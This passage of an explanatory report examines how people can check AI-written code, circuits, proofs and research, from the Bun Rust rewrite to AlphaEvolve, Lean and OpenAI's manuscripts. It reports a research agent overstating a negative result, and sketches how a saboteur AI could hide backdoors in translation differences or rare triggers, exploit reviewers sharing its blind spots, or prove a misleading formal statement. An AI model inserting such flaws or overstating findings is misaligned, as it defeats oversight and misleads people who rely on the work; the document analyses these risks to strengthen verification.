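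AI reviewers examined every line of the code but no person did, so whether it was "unreviewed" depends on whether AI review counts. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the rewrite as real engineering, citing the written guides, the trial run, the reviewers and the gradual work through the tests. This answers the charge of carelessness well, but it doesn't show how many flaws the procedure missed.

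Kelley also argues that the main way to eliminate bugs in any language is to spend engineering time on them. He points out that some of the improvements Sumner reports, such as a smaller program file, came from work the team could have done in Zig. Sumner's best evidence for Rust is the repair of a memory leak. After 2,000 builds of one test project, the Zig version used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version used 609 MB. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but hadn't merged the result, partly because Zig has no automatic clean-up. A fair test would give agents the same budget to repair the Zig version, but neither Sumner nor Kelley reports one.

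Sumner writes that his team was already fuzzing the Zig version's programming interfaces around the clock, but Kelley says the team told him on calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Kelley has his own reasons to be critical, since Bun used to donate $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig, but relations had soured and the donations stopped after the acquisition. In a Zig forum thread titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, one user regretted Kelley's emotional tone, while another thought it was fine for a personal blog.

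### Deliberate flaws

The checks on Bun were mainly meant to catch accidental mistakes, but a close translation also gives a saboteur less freedom than an ordinary programming task does. If an agent added a hidden branch that sent files to an outside address, the Zig source would have no matching code, and a reviewer comparing the two versions would have good reason to question it.

A saboteur would do better to exploit a difference between the two languages. The vanished `add_file` call broke a convenience for programmers, but the same mistake around a call that checks a password would let anyone log in. Bun has had several translation errors, so reviewers would probably take this for another.

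Fuzzing is unlikely to expose a backdoor triggered by one particular 64-bit number, since 100 billion random attempts have only about a one in 180 million chance of hitting it. A fuzzer that uses feedback from earlier attempts can do better, but a competent saboteur would write the check for that number so that a near miss looks the same as any other wrong number.

The larger weakness is that Claude wrote the code, reviewed it and carried out the security review. If training had given the model a tendency to write some kind of insecure code, the Claude reviewers might share that tendency and miss it. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, three AI reviewers approved turning off certificate checks. Using reviewers from another developer would reduce this risk, as a second, unrelated compiler does in Wheeler's method. But two language models trained on much of the same public code are probably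 less independent than two compilers.

### The rewritten Bun in use

People were running the new code long before its stable release. Sumner says Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and that startup became 10% faster on Linux but "barely anyone noticed" otherwise. Willison (2026) checked this in July by searching his own copy of Claude Code. He found the version number Bun 1.4.0, which had no stable release yet, and the names of 563 Rust source files. The cloud company Prisma also put a preview version into production. Prisma had struggled with memory leaks and with database connections that didn't recover after a pause, and found that the Rust version handled both perfectly.

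Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on 20 August. According to the release notes, *Bun 1.4* (2026), it fixes more than 2,900 issues, and Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. The notes attribute this drop to changes in how Bun manages memory and schedules clean-up, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the translation. Willison remarked that the notes played down the rewrite.

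Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September with 202 more fixes. One of them, described in *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), corrected an insecure way of checking certificates. When a program opened a secure connection and supplied its own `Host` header, which names the requested site, Bun checked the certificate against that name instead of the address it was connecting to. A program that copied the header from a user's request could therefore accept a certificate for the wrong site. The old behaviour matched that of a module in Node.js, the most established JavaScript runtime, so it may have been a design choice that predates the rewrite. A faithful translation preserves such choices, and tests that expect the old behaviour will still pass.

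One day later, version 1.4.2 fixed two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) reports that the more serious one was in `bun build`, which combines a project's files and renames variables. The command sometimes gave two variables the same name. Usually the resulting program failed to load, but in some cases it ran and computed wrong values. Suppose a function subtracts a fee of $2 from a refund of $50. If Bun renamed `fee` to `amount`, the function could subtract 2 from 2 and refund nothing. The function's source code would be correct, so reviewers couldn't find the problem by reading it, as with Thompson's compiler. The release notes don't connect either regression with the translation from Zig.

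### Human review when output doubles

The Bun rewrite was unusual, but people are also reviewing less of the everyday code that AI systems write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging).

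The average developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They are more confident of the direction than the size, because developers chose when and how much to use AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

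Review didn't keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose much faster than their share. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with human comments rose from about 39 to 65, so reviewers were doing more careful work in total, but not nearly enough to keep pace. At 400 lines an hour, the median pull request takes only nine minutes to read, so these changes, unlike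 Bun's million lines, are small enough for a person to review, but there are too many of them.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes after adopting AI, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to a bug fix within two weeks than to a new feature. But both measures depend on somebody noticing a problem. If a function occasionally pays a refund twice and an accountant finds out six months later, neither measure will record the error. The company also had unusually good conditions for adopting AI, with no limits on how much its developers could use the tools.

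Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Among these, pull requests from developers with little responsibility for the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The reverse happens with code written without AI, and a project would want the reverse if it couldn't assume that the contributor understood the change.

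The evidence that AI itself leads to less review is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and in a typical period the rate for AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people whose work gets little review. Among contributors the study classes as fleet operators, presumably because they run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, but only to about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout.

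## Circuit designs and the Pentium division flaw

When Bun 1.4.1 broke something that used to work, its developers published a correction the next day. Chip makers can rarely do that, because a chip's transistors can't be rearranged after it is built. AI systems now design circuits too, so flaws in their work can end up in hardware that people have to replace. Human engineers made one of the best-known circuit flaws, an error in the part of Intel's 1993 Pentium processor that divides numbers. In January 1995, Intel announced a charge of $475 million for replacing the chips.

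### Five missing entries in a table

The Pentium uses a fast version of long division that can recover from a slightly wrong digit. To divide 760 by 20, for example, a person could guess that the tens digit is 4. That is too high, since 40 × 20 is 800, but a next digit of −2 corrects it, and 40 − 2 gives the right answer, 38. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains that the Pentium works in base 4 and looks up each digit, from −2 to 2, in a table of 2,048 entries. It chooses the entry using the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder.

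A correct division never reaches some parts of the table, so Intel's engineers left them blank, and the circuit reads a blank as 0. But a division can reach five of the blank entries, which should have held a 2. The method can't correct for reading a 0 instead of a 2, so the rest of the answer comes out wrong. In the worst known case, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, a flawed Pentium gives 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Most errors are much smaller and first appear in the ninth or tenth digit.

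The flaw also affects only about one in 9 billion random divisions, because the circuit reaches a missing entry only if its adder produces a particular pattern several times in a row. However, a pair of numbers that triggers the error does so every time.

People disagree about the cause. Intel blamed a script that left out a few entries when it copied the table into the chip. *The Pentium Problem* mentions a rival account, in which somebody wrongly proved that no division would use those entries. *Intel's $475 million error*, which reconstructs the table from the transistors of a real chip, finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. These 16 are exactly the entries that would be missing if the engineers had used the wrong formula for the edge of the blank region, which is hard to explain as a copying error. Comparing the chip with the intended table would reveal a copying error but not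 a wrong formula, because the formula would make the intended table wrong too.

### How Nicely found the flaw

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, was studying twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. As he recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011), his program added up their reciprocals on several computers at once and calculated each sum by two methods as a precaution. In June 1994 one of its results disagreed with a published value. He spent months looking for the mistake in his own code, and for some time he blamed a bug he had found in his compiler.

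In October he noticed that a Pentium and an older Intel 486 gave different sums. He traced the difference to a single division, 1/824,633,702,441. He then ruled out the compiler by repeating the calculation in other software, and the motherboard by trying other computers, including one on display in an office supply store. When Intel's support desk had no explanation after six days, he emailed a dozen people and magazines.

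Intel's engineers had already found the flaw in May or June, and a corrected chip was available in small quantities, but the company hadn't told its customers or warned its support desk. According to Nicely, none of roughly a million users had noticed the flaw in more than a year. He found it because he ran the same calculation on two differently designed processors, much as Wheeler's method uses a second, unrelated compiler.

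### The dispute between Intel and IBM

Intel at first replaced a chip only if the customer could show that they needed the accuracy, because it estimated that an average spreadsheet user would see one error in 27,000 years. On 12 December, IBM Research (1994) estimated one error every 24 days, and IBM stopped shipping computers with Pentiums.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions that go wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
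| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

Intel had assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely, but IBM pointed out that spreadsheets often produce the risky ones. For example, computers can store 4.1 and 1.1 only approximately in binary, so 4.1 minus 1.1 gives a number slightly different from 3, with a long row of 1s that makes it a risky divisor. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who studied the flaw independently, called such numbers "bruised integers". He found the error rate ranged from one in 40 billion to one in a few thousand, depending on the program, according to Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*.

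This was IBM's stronger argument, but it accounts for only a factor of 90 in the disagreement. Most of the disagreement comes from the number of divisions. IBM's figure is 4,200 times Intel's because IBM assumed that a user's spreadsheet calculates continuously for 15 minutes a day.

Both companies had a financial interest in their answers, since Intel wanted to avoid a recall and IBM had a competing processor, the PowerPC. Nicely thought Intel was closer to the truth. For five years his workplace offered a reward to anyone who ran into the error in ordinary use on two public computers with the flaw, and nobody collected it. That suggests the flaw did little harm, but it doesn't show how often the error occurred, because few people would notice a wrong ninth digit. Edelman (1997) concluded that evaluating the risk "may very well be infeasible".

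On 20 December, Intel offered a new chip to anyone who asked. Nicely thought that correcting the flaw was not worth more than $100 million. According to *Pentium Division Bug Affair*, a recollection from MathWorks, which makes the mathematics program MATLAB, relatively few people asked for a replacement, so Intel probably spent much less than the $475 million. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Pentium FDIV*, Intel says it improved its checking methods afterwards and began to publish every flaw it found.

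### Correcting a chip after it is sold

Intel had to replace chips because it couldn't change the table, which was a pattern of transistors. The Pentium also had microcode, internal instructions that controlled its circuits, but nobody could rewrite that either.

Software could avoid the flaw by checking each divisor before dividing and, if it was risky, multiplying both numbers by 15/16. This leaves the answer unchanged but turns the risky bit pattern into a harmless one. The workaround slowed a computer by perhaps 20%, by Nicely's estimate. It protected only programs whose makers had rebuilt and reissued them.

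Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, had room for 60 replacement microcode instructions, which the computer loaded each time it started. Modern processors receive such patches for some flaws, so hardware can now be partly changed after it is made. But a patch can only work around a faulty circuit, and usually only where microcode controls that circuit.

A mistake in a chip's design can be expensive even if no faulty chip is ever sold. Factories print circuits using a set of masks, which work like stencils, and *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) estimates that a set for one of the newest manufacturing processes costs more than $30 million. If engineers find a flaw after the masks are made, replacing them can cost that much again.

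### Why testing can't rule out a flaw like this

Two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years. Engineers can skip some pairs because this kind of error doesn't depend on the numbers' signs or the position of the binary point, but testing the remaining 2^104 pairs would still take about 640 trillion years.

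Random tests can find a flaw that affects one division in 9 billion. Pratt calculated that a Pentium could do at most 2 million divisions a second, so it would typically hit the flaw within an hour or two. But such testing requires a finished chip and a reliable source of correct answers. Before the chip exists, engineers have to simulate it, which is far slower. If a simulation does 1,000 divisions a second, 9 billion of them take 104 days. Intel says it found the flaw after several trillion operations, in tests that continued after the chip went on sale.

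Passing a great many tests is also weak evidence that a design has no rarer flaws. If a divider passes a billion random tests a second for a year, its makers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one pair of inputs in 10^16. About 3 × 10^22 pairs could still give wrong answers, and a saboteur needs only one of them.

Checking the table directly would have been much easier, since it has only 2,048 entries and a formula gives the permitted digits for each. But if the engineers did use the wrong formula, checking every entry against it would have found no errors.

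### AlphaEvolve's circuit

In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced that an AI system of the same name had improved a circuit for a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google designs to train and run AI models. In this system, Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators score each version, and the models build on the best ones. AlphaEvolve worked on an arithmetic circuit in the part of the chip that multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, and the aim was to make it smaller and reduce its power use without changing what it calculates.

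AlphaEvolve found a way to remove some unnecessary bits from a circuit used for multiplication. It wrote the change in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe circuits, and Google integrated it into an upcoming TPU. Any model that runs on that chip depends on the circuit to multiply correctly.

Google says little about how it checked the change. Its announcement says that a proposal must pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still works correctly, but doesn't name the methods. The technical paper, *AlphaEvolve*, adds that TPU designers validated the change and that synthesis tools, the programs that turn Verilog into logic gates, independently found the same improvement. That makes the achievement smaller, but it's also some evidence that the change was safe, because those tools are supposed to preserve what a circuit does.

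The paper describes its checks in slightly more detail for another task, speeding up compiler-generated code. AlphaEvolve's versions had to match the original on random inputs throughout the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In the post, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said the system had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into the silicon. The post doesn't explain how anyone checked the circuit.

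### How equivalence checking works

Chip designers have a standard check for rewritten circuits, called *equivalence checking*, which proves that the old and new versions give the same output for every input. Google may well have used it, but doesn't say so.

Suppose a chip controls a door. The old circuit opens it if the visitor's badge is valid and it is daytime, or if the badge is valid and a guard is present. This takes three logic gates. The new circuit needs only two, because it opens the door if the badge is valid and it is either daytime or a guard is present. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which in this case works as follows:

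1. The engineer connects both circuits to the same three inputs: badge, daytime and guard.
2. She feeds their outputs into an XOR gate, which gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The joined circuit is called a miter.
3. A program translates the miter into a logical formula and adds the requirement that the XOR gate gives 1.
4. Another program, a SAT solver, looks for inputs that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

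For a circuit with several outputs, the engineer uses an XOR gate for each pair and checks whether any of them can give 1.

The solver can prove that the two door circuits match without trying all eight combinations of inputs, because two cases cover them all. If the badge is invalid, both circuits keep the door shut. If it is valid, both open the door exactly when it is daytime or a guard is present. In larger circuits, the same kind of reasoning can rule out enormous numbers of inputs at once, so a solver can sometimes cover 2^128 pairs, which is too many for anyone to test.

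Now suppose the new circuit opens the door if the badge is valid and it is daytime, or if a guard is present. The solver would return an input on which the circuits differ, such as an invalid badge at night with a guard present. The engineer could feed it to both circuits and see the mistake for herself.

She also doesn't have to trust the solver when it finds no difference, because many solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check, as in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026). Mathematicians use proof checkers in a similar way.

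Equivalence checking works against deliberate sabotage, unlike random testing. If AlphaEvolve had written a circuit that multiplied wrongly for one particular 64-bit number, random tests would almost certainly have missed it. A completed equivalence check would find that number or another on which the circuits differ, whether or not the flaw was deliberate, and nobody would need to trust the AI system or understand its design.

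Sometimes the solver stops without an answer. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) explains that circuits full of multipliers and adders are usually very hard to check, and a matrix multiplication unit consists largely of these components. Solvers do better when the two circuits have many matching parts, and *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) proposes a way to expose such matches. Removing a few bits leaves most of a circuit unchanged, so AlphaEvolve's first change was probably easy to check. A counterintuitive design may have far fewer matching parts, so checking it could be harder than Christiano's general argument about verification suggests.

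### What the old circuit specifies

AlphaEvolve's task suits this method because the old circuit specifies the output for every possible input, so nobody has to write down what the new circuit should do or think of cases to test. Bun's developers also had an old version to compare with, but they relied on tests and reviews, which can miss a difference.

Proving that a new circuit is equivalent to an old one doesn't show that the old one was right. If an AI system had rewritten the Pentium's divider in 1994 and proved the new version equivalent to the original, the new version would have had the same flaw. Intel's corrected divider would have failed an equivalence check against the original, and an engineer would have had to decide which of them gave the right answer.

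Calling a bit unnecessary can also involve an assumption about the circuit's inputs. Adding two numbers from 0 to 15 gives at most 30, which fits in five bits, so a sixth bit would always be 0 and removing it would be safe. But a bit may be unnecessary only because the rest of the chip never sends certain values. The old and new circuits then differ on those values, and engineers have to set the solver to ignore them. If the engineers are wrong about what the chip sends, the chip will make mistakes even though the proof is valid. The Pentium's blank entries depended on a similar belief about which parts of the table a division could reach. Google doesn't say which kind of bit AlphaEvolve removed.

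### Timing, power and leakage

Two circuits can compute the same function but behave differently as physical objects. If a signal takes too long to pass through the new gates, the chip may read the output before it is ready. Some early Intel 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers incorrectly at particular temperatures, voltages and speeds because their layout left too little electrical margin, though their logic could have passed an equivalence check. Intel sold the faulty chips for 16-bit software only.

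A new circuit may also draw more power than the chip can supply, or produce more heat than the chip can shed. It may also leak secrets, as Lampson's confined program could by varying how heavily it used the machine. If a circuit that encrypts data draws slightly more power whenever a bit of the secret key is 1, someone who measures the chip's power use can work out the key, even though the circuit's outputs are all correct. Engineers have other tools for checking timing and power, but they have to know which leaks to look for.

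A proof also covers only the description that the solver received. Other tools turn the Verilog into gates and the gates into a layout, and any of them could introduce a mistake, just as a compiler can. *Towards Equivalence Checking of Classical Circuits Using Quantum Computing* (2024) stresses that designers must ensure a circuit's function stays the same through all these steps.

### AI-designed chips without a predecessor

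In 2026 several start-ups announced that AI systems had designed whole chips. No older circuit could serve as the specification for these designs. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that their agent built a processor called VerCore in 12 hours from a 219-word list of requirements. By their comparison, VerCore is about as fast as a low-end Intel processor from 2011.

The requirements could be short because VerCore follows RISC-V, a public standard that defines what each instruction must do. The agent wrote its own tests and compared VerCore's behaviour with that of Spike, a reference simulator for the standard. The expected results therefore came from a source independent of the agent, but the comparison covered only the programs that the agent ran, so it didn't prove the design correct. Nobody had manufactured VerCore when Kundu described it in *An AI agent just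 designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. Elektroniktidningen's *En AI har designat en Riscfemma* reports that the design would need further work by hand before production. It also reports that the agent sometimes treated Verilog as a list of steps to carry out in order, although the parts of a circuit work at the same time.

Components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), an AI agent designed several simple processors. It built and tested the components well, but tests of the whole system "invariably revealed critical failures", which a person had to help the agent find and fix.

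In August 2026 Architect Labs announced Redwood, a chip for running AI models. Two engineers wrote the specification, and the company says that its AI system designed and "fully verified" the chip in under two weeks. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, so the company can still correct a flaw cheaply. These claims come from a press release, and the same AI system did both the design and the checking, as Claude did for Bun.

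Frostbite, a processor that a start-up announced in November, has even less to be compared with, because the start-up's AI agents reportedly invented the architecture too. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor, or 3.83 times on the 15 tasks that the AI hadn't tuned. Both figures come from tests run before any chip existed, and they measure efficiency, not whether the processor's answers are right.

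Designers can write a formal specification for a new chip and prove that the circuit meets it, but someone still has to check that the specification is correct. If Redwood's two engineers had put a wrong formula in theirs, as Intel's engineers apparently did with the division table, the AI system could have built the mistake into the chip and then proved that the circuit met the specification.

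## Research results in mathematics and machine learning

A research finding has its effect by changing what people believe. They then rely on it to prove further theorems, design products or train AI systems. Intel could offer its customers a new chip because they could remove the flawed one, and the company in the refund example could run its new function in a separate process with a limit of $200. A research finding has no part that people can remove, and an operating system cannot restrict what an engineer decides after reading that a training method is safe.

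Withdrawing a finding doesn't undo its effects, because many people who read it may never see the retraction. In May 2025 a journal published a study reporting that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on students' learning. The publisher, Springer Nature, retracted it nearly a year later because of discrepancies in the analysis. Jacobs reports in *A major study claiming ChatGPT improves student learning has been retracted* that by then the study had more than 500 citations and close to half a million readers.

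People can limit a finding's authority to some extent by treating it as an assumption. Number theorists have proved many theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they state this condition each time so that everyone knows which theorems to discard if the hypothesis turns out to be false. This works only as long as people keep track of which results depend on which. If ten results each depend on the one before, and each has a 95% chance of being sound, the whole chain has only about a 60% chance of being sound.

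### How Lean checks a proof

For some mathematical findings there is a check about as strong as equivalence checking is for circuits. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs that a computer checks. The final verdict comes from Lean's *kernel*, a small program that contains the basic rules of logic and very little else. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

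Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A proof goes roughly as follows:

1. By the definition of "even", one number is 2*a* and the other is 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers.
2. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b*.
3. By the distributive law, this equals 2(*a* + *b*).
4. The sum is twice a whole number, so it is even.

The kernel checks that each step follows from a definition, an earlier step or a theorem that it has already checked. If the third step had contained 2(*a* − *b*), the kernel would have rejected the proof, because no rule allows that step.

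A research-level proof has far more steps, and authors use other software to find them and fill in the details. None of that software has to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished steps wherever they came from. Even a careless or hostile AI author can't get a false step past a sound kernel. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written independent versions of it, so a suspicious user can check a proof with several of them.

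Lean also partly addresses Christiano's problem of a valid proof that hides a manipulative message. Once Lean's kernel has accepted a proof, people can rely on the theorem without reading the proof. Most mathematicians would still want to read it, since they usually care more about the ideas in a proof than about knowing that the theorem is true.

The word `sorry` makes Lean temporarily accept a step without proof, which is useful in unfinished work. Authors can also add their own assumptions, called axioms. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so a reviewer can find both. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years, with a Lean proof for each. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no `sorry`.

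### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't confirm that the statement means what the author claims in words.

For example, a famous conjecture holds that there are infinitely many twin primes, the pairs Nicely was studying when he found the Pentium flaw. Suppose an AI system announces a proof in Lean, and the formal statement is this:

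*For every natural number N, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, such that (p − q)² is at most 4.*

The statement looks like the twin prime conjecture, but it is easy to prove, and a proof would show nothing about twin primes. With ordinary subtraction, the condition would be correct. Two different primes greater than 2 can't be one apart, because one of them would be even, so the condition would require them to be exactly two apart. Squaring the difference makes the order of the primes irrelevant. But the natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 7 − 11 as 0 when it works with them. The condition therefore holds for any two primes as long as *p* is the smaller one. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, so the statement is true and the kernel would accept the proof.

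An author could easily make this mistake by accident, since Lean's rule for subtraction surprises many beginners, or could make it on purpose. Either way, a person has to read the formal statement and every new definition it relies on, and compare it with the claim. That is usually far less work than reading the proof, because a theorem that takes one page to state may have a thousand-page proof. Definitions from Lean's shared library are less of a worry than new ones, because many people have used them and would probably have noticed a mistake.

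### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to certain hard problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted at the time that mathematicians hadn't confirmed the major claims. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel didn't endorse the findings.

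In August, every result came with a Lean proof. This time only about 42% of the main results did, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some unformalised results might contain errors. It promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old versions public.

The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean's kernel catches this kind of mistake. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about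 OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's version, in which an internal audit found them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, credits outside experts. The difference matters somewhat because an audit that found the errors a day after publication could have found them beforehand.

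Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, and others may also be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, in some of the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean. He wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

The failures would help people estimate how many of the published proofs are wrong. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a faulty proof for each of the other 3,700. If the checks passed every correct proof and 2% of the faulty ones, OpenAI would have published 300 correct proofs and 74 faulty ones, so about one in five published proofs would be wrong.

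Without formal proofs, specialists have to find such errors by reading. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of AI-written proofs, that correctness at this level is hard to establish without expert review. If each of the 719 remaining manuscripts took a week to read, one specialist would need almost 14 years to read them all. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. He thought seven of them were relevant, and only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified results first.

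Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In an essay reprinted in Superinteressante as *"Matematicalipse"?*, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He found it so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. The proof may still be correct, but an error in it could go unnoticed for a long time.

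A correct proof may not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that the keeper of a website about these problems had missed. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have revealed the mistake, because the proofs were correct.

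### When the formal proof and the written paper differ

A month before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The solution consisted of a written paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does reflect a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

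If that is right, the theorem still stands, but the written argument has not been machine-checked. Mathematicians who learn a technique from the paper could use it elsewhere, believing that Lean had verified it. The xz Utils attacker exploited a similar mismatch, although nobody has suggested that OpenAI's mismatch was deliberate.

In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, meaning that this framework, on which much of particle physics depends, can be made mathematically rigorous. OpenAI let a committee of five physicists decide when to release the 1,147-page proof. The committee kept it private for about a month, then published it with their assessments. In the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critic of OpenAI complains that the assessments of the main result mostly just check whether the Lean version matches the claims in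 prose.

Only people can make that check, so the committee was right to start there. But the description of a result can also overstate it. OpenAI described some of the accompanying material as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. The blog post calls this description fraudulent because the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. This is one angry critic's judgement after a quick look, but other physicists can test the objection without following the proof, by checking whether the construction contains a Higgs field.

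### Two research questions that agents failed to answer

Machine learning has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, which checks mathematical proofs. A typical finding is that some method improves models in some respect, and the evidence is a set of experiments. Other researchers can repeat the experiments, but the conclusion usually covers models and situations that nobody tested, and no program can check whether the experiments justify it.

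Peer review, the usual way of judging machine learning research, is unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite these figures to explain why they wanted better-informed judges for research by AI agents. They gave an agent the main questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so it couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote each submission had already spent months on its question, and they graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

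One question was about personas, the characters a language model can take on, and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data that a model for tables receives, which can make its predictions unreliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments, and internet access. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on changed data a 1, both clear rejections.

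The lower-rated paper shows how a research result can do harm even if no program malfunctions. After several of its ideas for a detector failed, the agent argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". If other researchers had believed the conclusion, they might have stopped looking for a detector that works.

As far as Kirgis and colleagues could tell from the records, neither agent was trying to mislead anyone. Both dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted those claims. But the experiments were often small and used artificial or hand-picked data, so the agents dropped promising ideas too early. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

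AI reviewers criticised the drafts for many of the same reasons that human graders later did. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. AI reviewers may therefore be useful judges of such work, but since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

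Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and most of the same failures recurred. The sample is still very small, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. The graders may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do this kind of research.

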